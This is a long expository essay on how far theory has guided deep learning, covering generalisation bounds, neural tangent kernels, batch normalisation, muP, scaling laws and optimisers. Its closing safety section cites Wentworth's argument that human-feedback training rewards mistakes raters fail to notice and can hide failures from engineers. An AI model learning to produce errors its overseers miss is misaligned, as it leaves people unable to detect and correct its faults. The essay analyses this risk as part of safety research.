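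If the parts of a design do not interact, an engineer can test each one separately. With 20 parts and one alternative for each, that takes 20 trials plus a test of the original. If any part might interact with any other, the best design could be any of 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million.

Fleming and Sorenson suggest that science can lead inventors more directly to useful combinations, help them avoid useless ones, and give them a reason to persist after a disappointing result. In the engine example, someone who understood expansion would expect stronger steam alone to fail and would try it with the valve. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares science to a map of hilly ground. Always climbing upwards works on a single smooth slope, but among many hills it can leave you on a low one.

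To test the idea, Fleming and Sorenson analysed about 17,000 US patents granted in May and June 1990. The patent office files each patent under one or more narrow subclasses of technology, which they treated as its components. They first estimated how easily inventors could combine each component with others:

ease = number of different components previously combined with it / number of earlier patents containing it

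They then calculated how strongly a patent's components depend on one another, which they called coupling:

coupling = number of components in the patent / sum of their ease scores

A component that appeared in 100 earlier patents, combined with 50 different other components, has an ease of 50 / 100, or 0.5. A patent that combines two such components has a coupling of 2 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 2. If each had been combined with only 10 others, its ease would be 0.1 and the patent's coupling would be 10.

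Fleming and Sorenson treated a patent's citation of a scientific publication as a sign that the inventor had used science, and measured the patent's usefulness by later citations to it. Science made little difference when the coupling between an invention's components was low, and its advantage grew as coupling increased. This helps to reconcile the conflicting anecdotes, because whether trial and error is enough could depend on the design.

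The measure of coupling is indirect, though. Inventors may combine a component with only a few others because the combinations are difficult, or because nobody wants to buy the resulting products. Fleming and Sorenson's explanation predicts this pattern, but other explanations remain possible.

### How strongly a network's parts interact

Neural networks have some features of a strongly coupled design. The best learning rate depends on the batch size and on the network's width, and Rahimi and Recht observed that the parts of a training setup have adapted to one another. Hugging Face's engineers tested changes largely one at a time, a method that can give misleading results when the parts interact strongly.

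The theory that lets engineers carry a learning rate over from a small network to a large one also fits Fleming and Sorenson's account, since it largely removes the interaction between learning rate and network size. But this is a single favourable example, chosen in the same way as the nuclear reactor and the telescope.

Engineers routinely replace one part of a network while keeping most of the rest. SmolLM3's team, for example, could change the attention heads in Llama's layout without redesigning the whole model. This would rarely work if every part depended strongly on every other. Because trials are cheap, engineers can also try many combinations that a bridge builder could not afford to.

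The billions of weights inside a network also interact, but this hinders training less than one might expect because gradient descent adjusts them all together. Fleming and Sorenson's account of search applies instead to how engineers choose the design and hyperparameters.

Neural networks therefore seem to be a mixed case, and engineers could measure how mixed by testing changes alone and in pairs. Two changes that lower the loss by 0.02 and 0.03 separately should together lower it by about 0.05 if they do not interact. A much smaller or larger improvement would reveal an interaction. Testing every pair among twenty changes would take 190 small training runs, plus 20 for the single changes. A team that already runs more than a hundred ablations for one model could do this, although small runs would miss any interaction that appears only in large networks.

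## Theories of deep learning that did not hold

The third premise of the wait-and-see argument is that theory has contributed little to progress in deep learning. Supporters of this premise can cite several theories that failed. Classical learning theory could not explain why large networks work, and two later ideas, one about very wide networks and the other about a popular training technique, also fell short.

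### Why large networks seemed bound to fail

Classical learning theory compares a model's error on its training data with its true error, meaning its error rate on new data of the same kind. A low training error can be due to luck. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, about one of them will get ten heads by luck alone. In the same way, the more networks training can choose from, the more likely one of them is to fit the training data by chance.

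Suppose someone picks a network before seeing the data and then tests it on n examples. The chance that its error on those examples is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). If there are N networks to choose from, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. Setting that equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a generalisation bound:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

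The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever network training selects.

Let n be 50,000 and δ be 0.05. A model with ten weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 222. The square root is then 0.047, so the true error is at most about 5 percentage points above the training error.

A network with 1,649,402 weights has about 2 to the power of 52.8 million settings. The square root in the bound is then 19, so the bound allows the true error to be 1,900 percentage points above the training error. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Getting the square root below 1 would take more than 18 million training examples.

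Counting settings is crude, but the classical alternative, VC dimension, gives a similar answer. The VC dimension of a class of networks is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that for common designs it grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports that a first layer of just 72 units makes such bounds vacuous for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

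A vacuous bound does not predict failure. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the theorems guarantee good generalisation for simple classes of models but do not imply that complex ones generalise badly. The usual statistical intuition was the stronger claim that a perfect fit to the training data is a sign that the model will do poorly on new data.

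### Networks that memorised random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes such as cats and ships. The network had 1,649,402 weights. It fitted every training image and still classified about 86 per cent of new ones correctly.

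Defenders of the classical theory had the reasonable reply that gradient descent might reach only a small, simple subset of the possible settings, in which case the N in the bound should be much smaller.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same hyperparameters. The labels now had nothing to do with the images, so a method that could reach only simple networks should have fitted them badly. Here are the results without weight decay or other techniques meant to prevent memorising:

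| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on the correct ones. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95 per cent of the random labels.

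Suppose a bound on how far test accuracy can fall below training accuracy depends only on the network design and the training method. It must then be the same for true and random labels, because the design and method were the same for both. For the small Inception network, the gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Any such bound must therefore allow a gap of 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels.

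Techniques meant to prevent memorising could not explain the success either. When they were all turned off on ImageNet with true labels, test accuracy fell from 78 to 60 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing.

### Bounds that grow with more data

After this experiment, theorists tried to derive bounds from the trained network itself. Many of these bounds treat a network as simple if its weights are small or close to their starting values.

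Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST to examine how uniform convergence bounds change as the training data grow. They found that using sixteen times as much data cut the test error by about 70 per cent but made the bounds more than six times larger, because the weights moved further from where they started. This problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

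Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, a method that nearly all these bounds use. It requires training error to be close to true error for every network that training might produce, on all but a small fraction of unlucky data sets. The excluded data sets must be the same for every network.

In one of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, the data are points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. A network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell which sphere a new point was on. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point onto the other sphere and changed its label. The network got all of these points wrong. Its boundary between the spheres was good enough for random new points, but it bulged around each training point, so the nearest point on the other sphere fell on the wrong side.

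The moved points look like any other random sample from the two spheres, so a bound cannot exclude them as an unlucky sample. Every trained network has its own set of such points, and excluding all the sets would exclude most possible data. A uniform convergence bound must therefore allow for an error of nearly 100 per cent, even though the networks generalise well.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for a simple linear model and relied on experiments for the network with 100,000 units. The result may not apply to networks trained with weight decay. But it shows that a bound of this kind can fail even if it covers only the networks that training produces, all of which have low true error.

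### Choosing among perfect fits

Many different networks can fit the same training data, and many theorists now ask which one training will select. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 1 and the answer 2. The weights (1, 1) fit this example perfectly, and so do (100, −98). For new inputs of 1 and 1.1, the weights (1, 1) predict 2.1, while (100, −98) predict −7.8. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally, so it ends at (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

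This preference helps explain double descent. As a model gets larger, its test error often falls, rises until the model is just big enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. A larger model can fit the data perfectly in more ways, and some of these fits may be smoother. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand about 95 per cent of double descent, but says the more general question of when fitting noisy data does harm is unsolved.

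Small weights cannot fully explain why a model does well on new data. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST digits before fitting a simple model, the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error halved.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that researchers did not need to rethink generalisation, because an older and more general form of the bound already covers large networks. It replaces ln N with ln(1/P), where P is a weighting given to each network before anyone sees the data. P can be larger for networks that compress into a small file. If someone could compress the small Inception network from 6.6 megabytes to about 700 bytes, the square root would fall from 19 to 0.2, however many parameters the network had.

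Dziugaite and Roy used a related method to obtain what they believe were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, they guaranteed an error below 16 to 22 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent from testing on new data. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In effect, it guarantees that the model predicts the next token better than a random guess among 29,000 tokens. The model's measured performance is equivalent to a random guess among about 165.

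Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds like Wilson's are tight only if the networks that fit the data can be compressed, which depends on an assumption about the data. The objection seems right. The bound can show that a particular compressed network will generalise, but it doesn't explain why such networks can fit photographs and text.

### An exact theory of infinitely wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, took a different approach and worked out what happens to training as the layers become infinitely wide. Their theory assigns a number to each pair of inputs:

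K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ × ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ is how fast that output changes as weight i changes. The sum runs over all the weights. When K is large for two photographs, a training step that corrects the output for one also changes the other's output a lot.

In most networks, K changes during training. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, for example, K is (a² + b²)xx′, which changes as a and b do. But the output of a very wide network sums contributions from so many units that tiny changes in each are enough to fit the data. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays fixed throughout training in the limit of infinite width. If the loss is the squared error, training then follows a linear equation that can be solved exactly.

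This was an advance, and Simon and colleagues describe later work that accurately predicts how well networks of this kind generalise. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) reports that an infinitely wide version of an 11-layer image network classified 77 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. This was within 5 per cent of the accuracy of the same design at ordinary width, when that network was trained without batch normalisation or altered copies of the images.

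The theory of infinitely wide networks leaves out feature learning. A feature is a pattern that a hidden unit responds to, such as an edge or a patch of fur, and ordinary networks learn useful features during training. In the networks the theory describes, each hidden unit's response to a given image barely changes from its random starting value. As a result, the theory often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need.

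Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 units that learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 30, the loss fell although the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls training with nearly fixed weights "lazy" and shows that almost any model can train this way if its output is scaled suitably. The behaviour therefore comes from the choice of scale and is not specific to neural networks.

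The infinite-width theorem is still correct, but the training it describes differs from most practice. Theorists have since found another infinite-width limit, in which features do change during training, and engineers use results from it to set learning rates.

### A useful technique with the wrong explanation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. It rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If three examples give a unit the values 2, 4 and 6, they become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then multiplies and shifts the results by amounts it learns. Networks with this step usually train faster, and engineers soon adopted it widely.

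Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", in which each layer has to keep adjusting to new inputs because the layers before it are changing too. As *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) notes, critics had pointed out that nobody had rigorously shown this.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the accepted explanation that batch normalisation helps by keeping layers' inputs stable. They added random noise after the normalisation step and changed the noise's mean and variance at every training step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. If the explanation were right, most of the benefit should have disappeared, but the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better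 than one without normalisation.

A more direct measure of the shift is the change in a layer's gradient when the earlier layers update. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had as much shift as those without it, or more.

The replacement explanation is that normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient changes less as the weights move. Engineers can then use a higher learning rate without overshooting. Early in training, the gradient was up to about a hundred times more stable with normalisation. Other ways of rescaling the values worked about as well and also made the loss smoother, even though they increased the shift. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) states the smoothing effect as a mathematical result, but the result guarantees a large benefit only in certain situations.

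### Unsuitable theory or the wrong theories

One can make a good case from this record that theory is unsuited to deep learning. In 1995 Breiman asked why networks with so many weights do not overfit their data and why gradient descent does not get stuck in bad solutions. Twenty-five years later, Zdeborová wrote in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* that both questions were still open. By then engineers had built far better networks, partly by using a technique whose explanation was wrong. Anyone who had kept networks small enough for the classical bounds would have missed most of that progress. The newer theories have large gaps too. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of research on models that fit their training data perfectly, acknowledges that none of the results it covers shows a benefit from adding layers.

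The other reading is that these were the wrong theories, and that researchers refuted them or found their limits. This seems to fit the details better, because we can say what went wrong in each case. The classical bounds had to hold for any data, including random labels, so they could not use the patterns in real photographs. The infinite-width theory kept the features almost fixed. The explanation of batch normalisation was a plausible guess that became popular before anyone tested it properly.

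Researchers also corrected the newer ideas quickly. They identified lazy training within six months of the paper on infinite width, and tested the explanation of batch normalisation a little over three years after it appeared. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, two of the researchers behind the random-label experiment, had recently published a generalisation bound, and they explained in the new paper why that bound could not account for the results. The classical theory lasted much longer. Breiman had raised the problem 21 years before the random-label experiment.

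Zdeborová compares deep learning to physics just before quantum mechanics, when experiments had produced results that no existing theory could explain. She thinks the field had plenty of people proving rigorous theorems and plenty trying to reduce test error, but needed more who ran experiments to understand the results. If she is right, the earlier theories failed partly because too few researchers worked this way.

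The comparison with physics is encouraging only if a better theory arrives. Anyone can go on indefinitely excusing each failed theory by saying it was the wrong one. The excuse becomes more convincing if a later theory correctly predicts something engineers did not already know from their trials.

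## Theory and empirical laws that guide training today

The best candidate for such a prediction is maximal update parameterisation, or muP, a set of rules for changing a network's starting weights and learning rates as the network gets wider. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it in 2021 from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, and it lets engineers reuse a small model's learning rate on a large one. Most other tools used in large training runs come more from measurement than from theory. To judge premise 3, we need to look at the basis for each tool.

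### Keeping features learning as a network widens

The width of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer. Take a network with a single input x and n hidden units. Unit i multiplies the input by a weight uᵢ, and the output adds up the units' values after multiplying each by a second weight vᵢ:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x

Under the usual rules, the u weights start at a typical size of 1 and the v weights at 1/√n, so that the output starts at about the same size whatever the width. Let x be 1. A step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ and θvᵢ to each uᵢ, where θ depends on the network's error. The output then changes by about

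θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + θ(v₁² + … + vₙ²)

The first sum is about n and the second is about 1. If θ is 0.1, the output changes by about 10 in a network with 100 hidden units and by about 1,000 in a network with 10,000, so training a wide network this way would fail at once.

Dividing the learning rate by n makes the output change by about 0.1 at any width, but almost all of that change comes from the v weights. With 10,000 units, each u weight moves by only about 0.0000001, so the hidden units keep their random starting features. This is the lazy training that made the first theory of infinitely wide networks unrealistic.

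Under muP, the v weights start at a typical size of 1/n and have a learning rate of 1/n, while the u weights have a learning rate of n. Each of the two sums now contributes about θ, so the output changes by about 0.2 regardless of width. Each u weight also moves by about 0.1, a tenth of its starting size, so the network keeps learning features at any width.

Engineers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. In a hidden unit with n inputs, the contributions of the random starting weights partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only like √n. The changes made by training line up with the inputs instead of cancelling, so their effect grows like n. To offset this growth, the learning rate for hidden layers must shrink in proportion to 1/n.

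### From a narrow model to a wide one

Suppose engineers find that the best learning rate for the hidden layers of a model 256 units wide is 0.0032. To follow muP for a model 16 times wider, at 4,096 units, they divide that rate by 16, to 0.0002. They also divide the typical size of the starting weights by 4 in the hidden layers and by 16 in the output layer, and leave it unchanged in the input layer.

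Yang, Hu and colleagues tested such transfers in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Under the usual rules, the best learning rate for a simple image network changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, but under muP it hardly changed. They then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and a width of 256, and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. Tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model, which performed about as well as a published GPT-3 model twice its size.

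The GPT-3 comparison is flawed because the team trained its own model with more precise arithmetic than the original, and a second baseline used the wrong kind of attention by mistake. A smaller translation test is cleaner. The team spent the same amount of computation either tuning a model directly or tuning a version a quarter as wide and copying its settings to the full model, and repeated the search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with muP and 35.00 with direct tuning. When the team copied settings from the narrow model without muP, training failed.

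The improvement in the score is small, but engineers had used a theory to set up a network they had not yet trained. The theory does not fully explain why the method is so useful, though. Transfer saves money only if the best learning rate stops changing at a width where the loss is still improving, and *Tensor Programs V* leaves this unexplained. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as width grows, but only for networks without the nonlinear operations that real ones use.

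### What engineers found when they used muP

*Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that several companies that publish their training recipes have used versions of muP. Meta used an in-house technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used muP.

Kosson's group also found that muP works partly for a reason other than the one in its theory. The rule for hidden layers assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of inputs. In Llama-style models, this was true only briefly at the start of training. One reason is that the theory describes networks whose width is much larger than their batch size, whereas the group's batches contained about a million tokens and its widest layers had about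 6,000 inputs.

Once that difference in alignment disappears, wide and narrow networks need updates of the same size relative to their weights. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, makes this possible. With Adam, the pull and the updates eventually balance, and the relative size of an update then depends only on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. Engineers who get good results from muP usually raise the weight decay as they lower the learning rate. In the example above, they might raise it from 0.1 to 1.6, which keeps the product at 0.00032.

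Later in training, then, the lower learning rate makes little difference, and muP mainly gives wide networks a gentler start. Kosson and colleagues often got much the same benefit without muP by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning. As with batch normalisation, muP was useful even though part of the explanation for it was wrong.

An empirical law has also outperformed muP in a large test. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion weights and fitted a formula for the best learning rate. The best rate falls by about 14 per cent when the model doubles in size and by about 22 per cent when the data double. They then used the formula to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and both did better than models trained with muP settings. After a final phase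 of training, the smaller model answered 43.5 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 42.2 per cent for the muP version.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer designs need muP less. Many now include QK-Norm, which rescales signals inside the attention mechanism. When the researchers removed it from their calculation, those signals grew with width, as the theory predicts, so engineers had already found another way to control the problem that muP addresses. But the team tested only its own version of muP on one type of model, and other results are more favourable to muP. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that, with muP, the best peak learning rate carried over from narrow to wide models of a similar type, although longer runs needed lower rates. It therefore combines muP with a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long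 needs half the learning rate.

Engineers also have to check that muP works for each new kind of network. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) applied it to networks that approximate calculations in particle physics, and training became unstable at the largest sizes. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) lists several extensions of muP to other designs and optimisers.

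### Dividing computation between size and data

Scaling laws have probably influenced more decisions than muP, and nobody derived them from a theory. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by training many models and fitting the curve to their losses.

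Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 6ND in all. Suppose a company can afford 6 × 10²³ operations, so that N multiplied by D is 10²³. To keep the arithmetic simple, let E be 1.8, A be 400, B be 1,100, and both exponents be one third. These are round numbers, but they give realistic results:

| Weights | Tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.200 | 0.047 | 2.047 |
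| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.097 | 0.098 | 1.995 |
| 280 billion | 0.36 trillion | 0.061 | 0.155 | 2.016 |

The small model has too few weights to make good use of its data, and the largest has too little data for its size. The best choice is close to the middle row, which has about 20 tokens per weight and where the two fractions are equal. With equal exponents, the best ratio of tokens to weights is the same for any budget, so a company with 100 times as much computation should make both the model and the dataset ten times as large.

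### How Chinchilla overturned the first recommendation

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws implying that a company with 100 times as much computation should make its model about 29 times as large but train it on only about 3.5 times as much data. Other companies followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens.

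In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

Later researchers traced the 2020 error to details of the experiments, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Kaplan's group used small models and measured their size without counting the weights in the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. In a network with six layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that table holds about 26 million weights, more than the rest of the network. In GPT-3 it holds less than 1 per cent of the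 weights. Leaving it out distorted the measured effect of size most in small models, which tilted the fitted curve. The group also raised the learning rate over the same number of steps at the start of every run, which was too slow for the small models.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recommendations lead to similar efficiency at the sizes Kaplan's group tested but different efficiency at larger ones. The 2020 curve gave engineers no sign of this difference. Someone with a theory that predicted the exponents could have noticed that the fit was wrong before anyone built Gopher.

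The episode also gives wait-and-see advocates a good argument. Researchers corrected the mistake within about two years by running better experiments, without knowing why loss follows a power law, and the mistake wasted computation but killed no one. Engineers then went beyond the Chinchilla recipe by considering how their models would be used, since the formula minimises the computation needed for training but ignores the computation needed to run the model afterwards. SmolLM3, which had to run on a phone, was trained on about 3,700 tokens per weight.

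### Deriving an exponent from the statistics of text

Until recently, researchers could only find a language model's scaling exponents by fitting them to training runs. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the data exponent b from two measurable properties of text.

Nearby words predict each other better than distant ones. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n places apart weakens like 1/nᵝ. A sample of D tokens contains random noise of about 1/√D, so a network can learn to use only those correlations that are stronger than the noise. The useful context therefore reaches back about D^(1/2β) tokens. Suppose also that seeing n earlier tokens brings the loss closer to its minimum, with the remaining gap shrinking like 1/nᵞ. Putting the two together gives

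b = γ / 2β

Cagnetta's group measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. These values predict an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. At these rates, halving the part of the loss that more data can remove takes about 42 times as many stories, or about 136 times as much Wikipedia text. The group then trained small language models of two designs on different amounts of text, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

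This is a real prediction because no parameter was adjusted to fit the learning curve, but the researchers still needed trained networks to make it. They estimated γ from how a trained model's loss fell as it saw more context. Several kinds of model gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while companies train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The formula also gives only b, so an engineer would still have to fit the other four numbers before dividing a budget.

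Other explanations remain possible. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments on random walks that produced power laws even though the data had no obvious power law. Simon and colleagues think the exponents may also depend on the network's design and the optimiser. If they do, theory could become more useful, because engineers might find a design with a better exponent. Convolutional networks trained on artificial data with a simple hierarchy have already learned faster than Cagnetta's formula predicts.

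### Training at the edge of stability

Theorists have made more progress on a regularity in how a network's weights change during training. In the one-weight example with loss (θ − 3)², training failed at learning rates above 1. The curvature of that loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes, is 2 everywhere. In general, gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss overshoots the minimum by more at each step when the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

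In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks can keep learning at that limit, without a learning rate low enough to stay below it. When they trained on the whole dataset at every step, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then stayed there while the loss kept falling. It settled near 100 with a learning rate of 0.02 and near 200 with 0.01. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

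A loss with two variables shows why training does not break down:

L = ½sx²

Here x is the position across a valley and s is the valley's curvature, which training can also change. If the learning rate is 0.1, the limit on s is 20. Suppose s starts at 21 and x at 5. The first step overshoots to −5.5, which is further from the bottom than before. But lowering s also reduces the loss, so the same step cuts s to 19.75. This moves the network to a wider part of the valley, where the next step overshoots only to 5.36.

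In a real network, something keeps pushing the curvature up and these swings push it back down, so the curvature stays near the limit. Cohen's group showed in 2025 (as described by Simon and colleagues) that a smooth path with a penalty on curvature closely matches the whole course of training for several optimisers. The learning rate helps set the strength of this penalty, so it affects both where training goes and how fast.

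This theory is fully causal because it predicts how changing the learning rate will affect the curvature. However, nobody has explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks, and the 2025 account covers training on the whole dataset at each step, which requires far too much computation for language models. Engineers also cannot use the theory to determine which learning rate will produce the best model.

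### Optimisers that began with theory

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published the optimiser Adam in 2014 with a proof that it would converge on certain simple problems. In 2018 other researchers found a mistake in the proof and constructed simple problems on which Adam fails. Engineers kept using Adam because it trained their networks well.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, has a closer connection to the theory of wide networks. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) showed that following muP amounts to keeping the spectral norm of each layer's weights, and of each update to them, at the right size. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a signal. For a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the right size is the same at every width. Jeremy Bernstein later worked on Muon.

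Muon adjusts the update that ordinary training would make to a layer so that it stretches signals by about the same factor in every direction. If an update would stretch one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, Muon changes both factors to 1. This controls the spectral norm and lets the network learn from patterns that would otherwise barely affect it. Kosson and colleagues suggest that such updates may also avoid the changes in alignment that undermine muP.

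Trial and error also contributed to Muon, which Jordan's team refined in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In 2025 Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as a standard version of Adam, and used a modified form to train Kimi K2. Researchers at Stanford who tuned the rival optimisers carefully found a smaller speedup for Muon and similar methods, about 1.4 times for models with 100 million weights and only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

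### Where the efficiency gains came from

An earlier study had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation language models needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each innovation contributed to this gain. They changed parts of a small transformer, the design behind modern language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed to match its earlier performance.

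Most changes had little effect. Better normalisation and better optimisers each saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, which is direct evidence that the parts of a network interact. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with a transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together produced only 7.9.

The larger gains appeared only with more computation. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, and the transformer's advantage over it grew with scale. By extrapolating, Gundlach's group could account for a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023:

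| Source of the gain | Estimated factor | What engineers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | Informal reasoning and experiments |
| Changing from Kaplan's recommendation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | An empirical law |
| Everything else in the estimate | about 2.6 | Mostly experiments |

The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 had reasons for its design. In an LSTM, information from an early word has to pass through many steps, where it can be lost. Attention connects any two words directly and lets a computer process the words in parallel. Like Watt when he diagnosed the cold cylinder, the researchers understood one particular fault without having a general theory. They relied on test scores to show that the design worked, and had no theory to predict how its advantage would grow. Some later improvements had even less justification. When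 Noam Shazeer proposed a type of hidden layer that many language models now use, he offered no explanation for its success and credited "divine benevolence".

These estimates are rough. Gundlach's largest transformer had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 depend on long extrapolations, and the original 22,000 may be about ten times too high. The method also leaves out muP's contribution, because it compares models whose learning rates the researchers have already tuned, and muP mainly reduces the compute needed for tuning. Even so, premise 3 would be wrong about the past only if theory accounted for a much larger share of the gains.

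An AI safety researcher who reviewed the case for a theory of deep learning in 2026 reached a similar view, calling muP the main and perhaps only application of theory and adding that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from toy models. Within days the researcher softened this verdict after reading earlier work on how signals pass through random networks. That work had led to muP over several years, so muP looked more like the product of a tradition that builds on its results and makes predictions that hold up in practice than like one person's lucky success.

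The softer verdict seems right. Deriving muP from a toy model is still theory if it correctly predicts what engineers should do at a width they have not tried. But the researcher still doubted that anyone would soon explain why networks generalise or which features they learn, and none of the tools that guide training today depends on knowing either.

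## Safety when trial and error may not be enough

Engineers can make a network more capable without knowing what it has learned, because they can keep any change that raises its score. Making it safe in the same way works only if trials take few resources and engineers can see a failure and recover from it, which is premise 4 of the wait-and-see argument.

Trial and error works only if engineers notice failures, can try again after them, and test under conditions similar enough to real use for the failures to appear. Steam boilers were a fairly easy case, because explosions were obvious and the country survived hundreds of them. All three conditions may be harder to meet with advanced AI.

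### Failures that stay out of sight

Trial and error works well in most fields, and Wentworth (2022) thinks in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people would probably survive advanced AI if it worked there too. He therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on how it could fail. For example, he imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also let programs fail silently, so customers are no better off and nobody sees what needs fixing.

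Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Raters sometimes miss mistakes, so training also rewards the kinds of mistakes people tend to miss. This can happen even if the model cannot deceive anyone.

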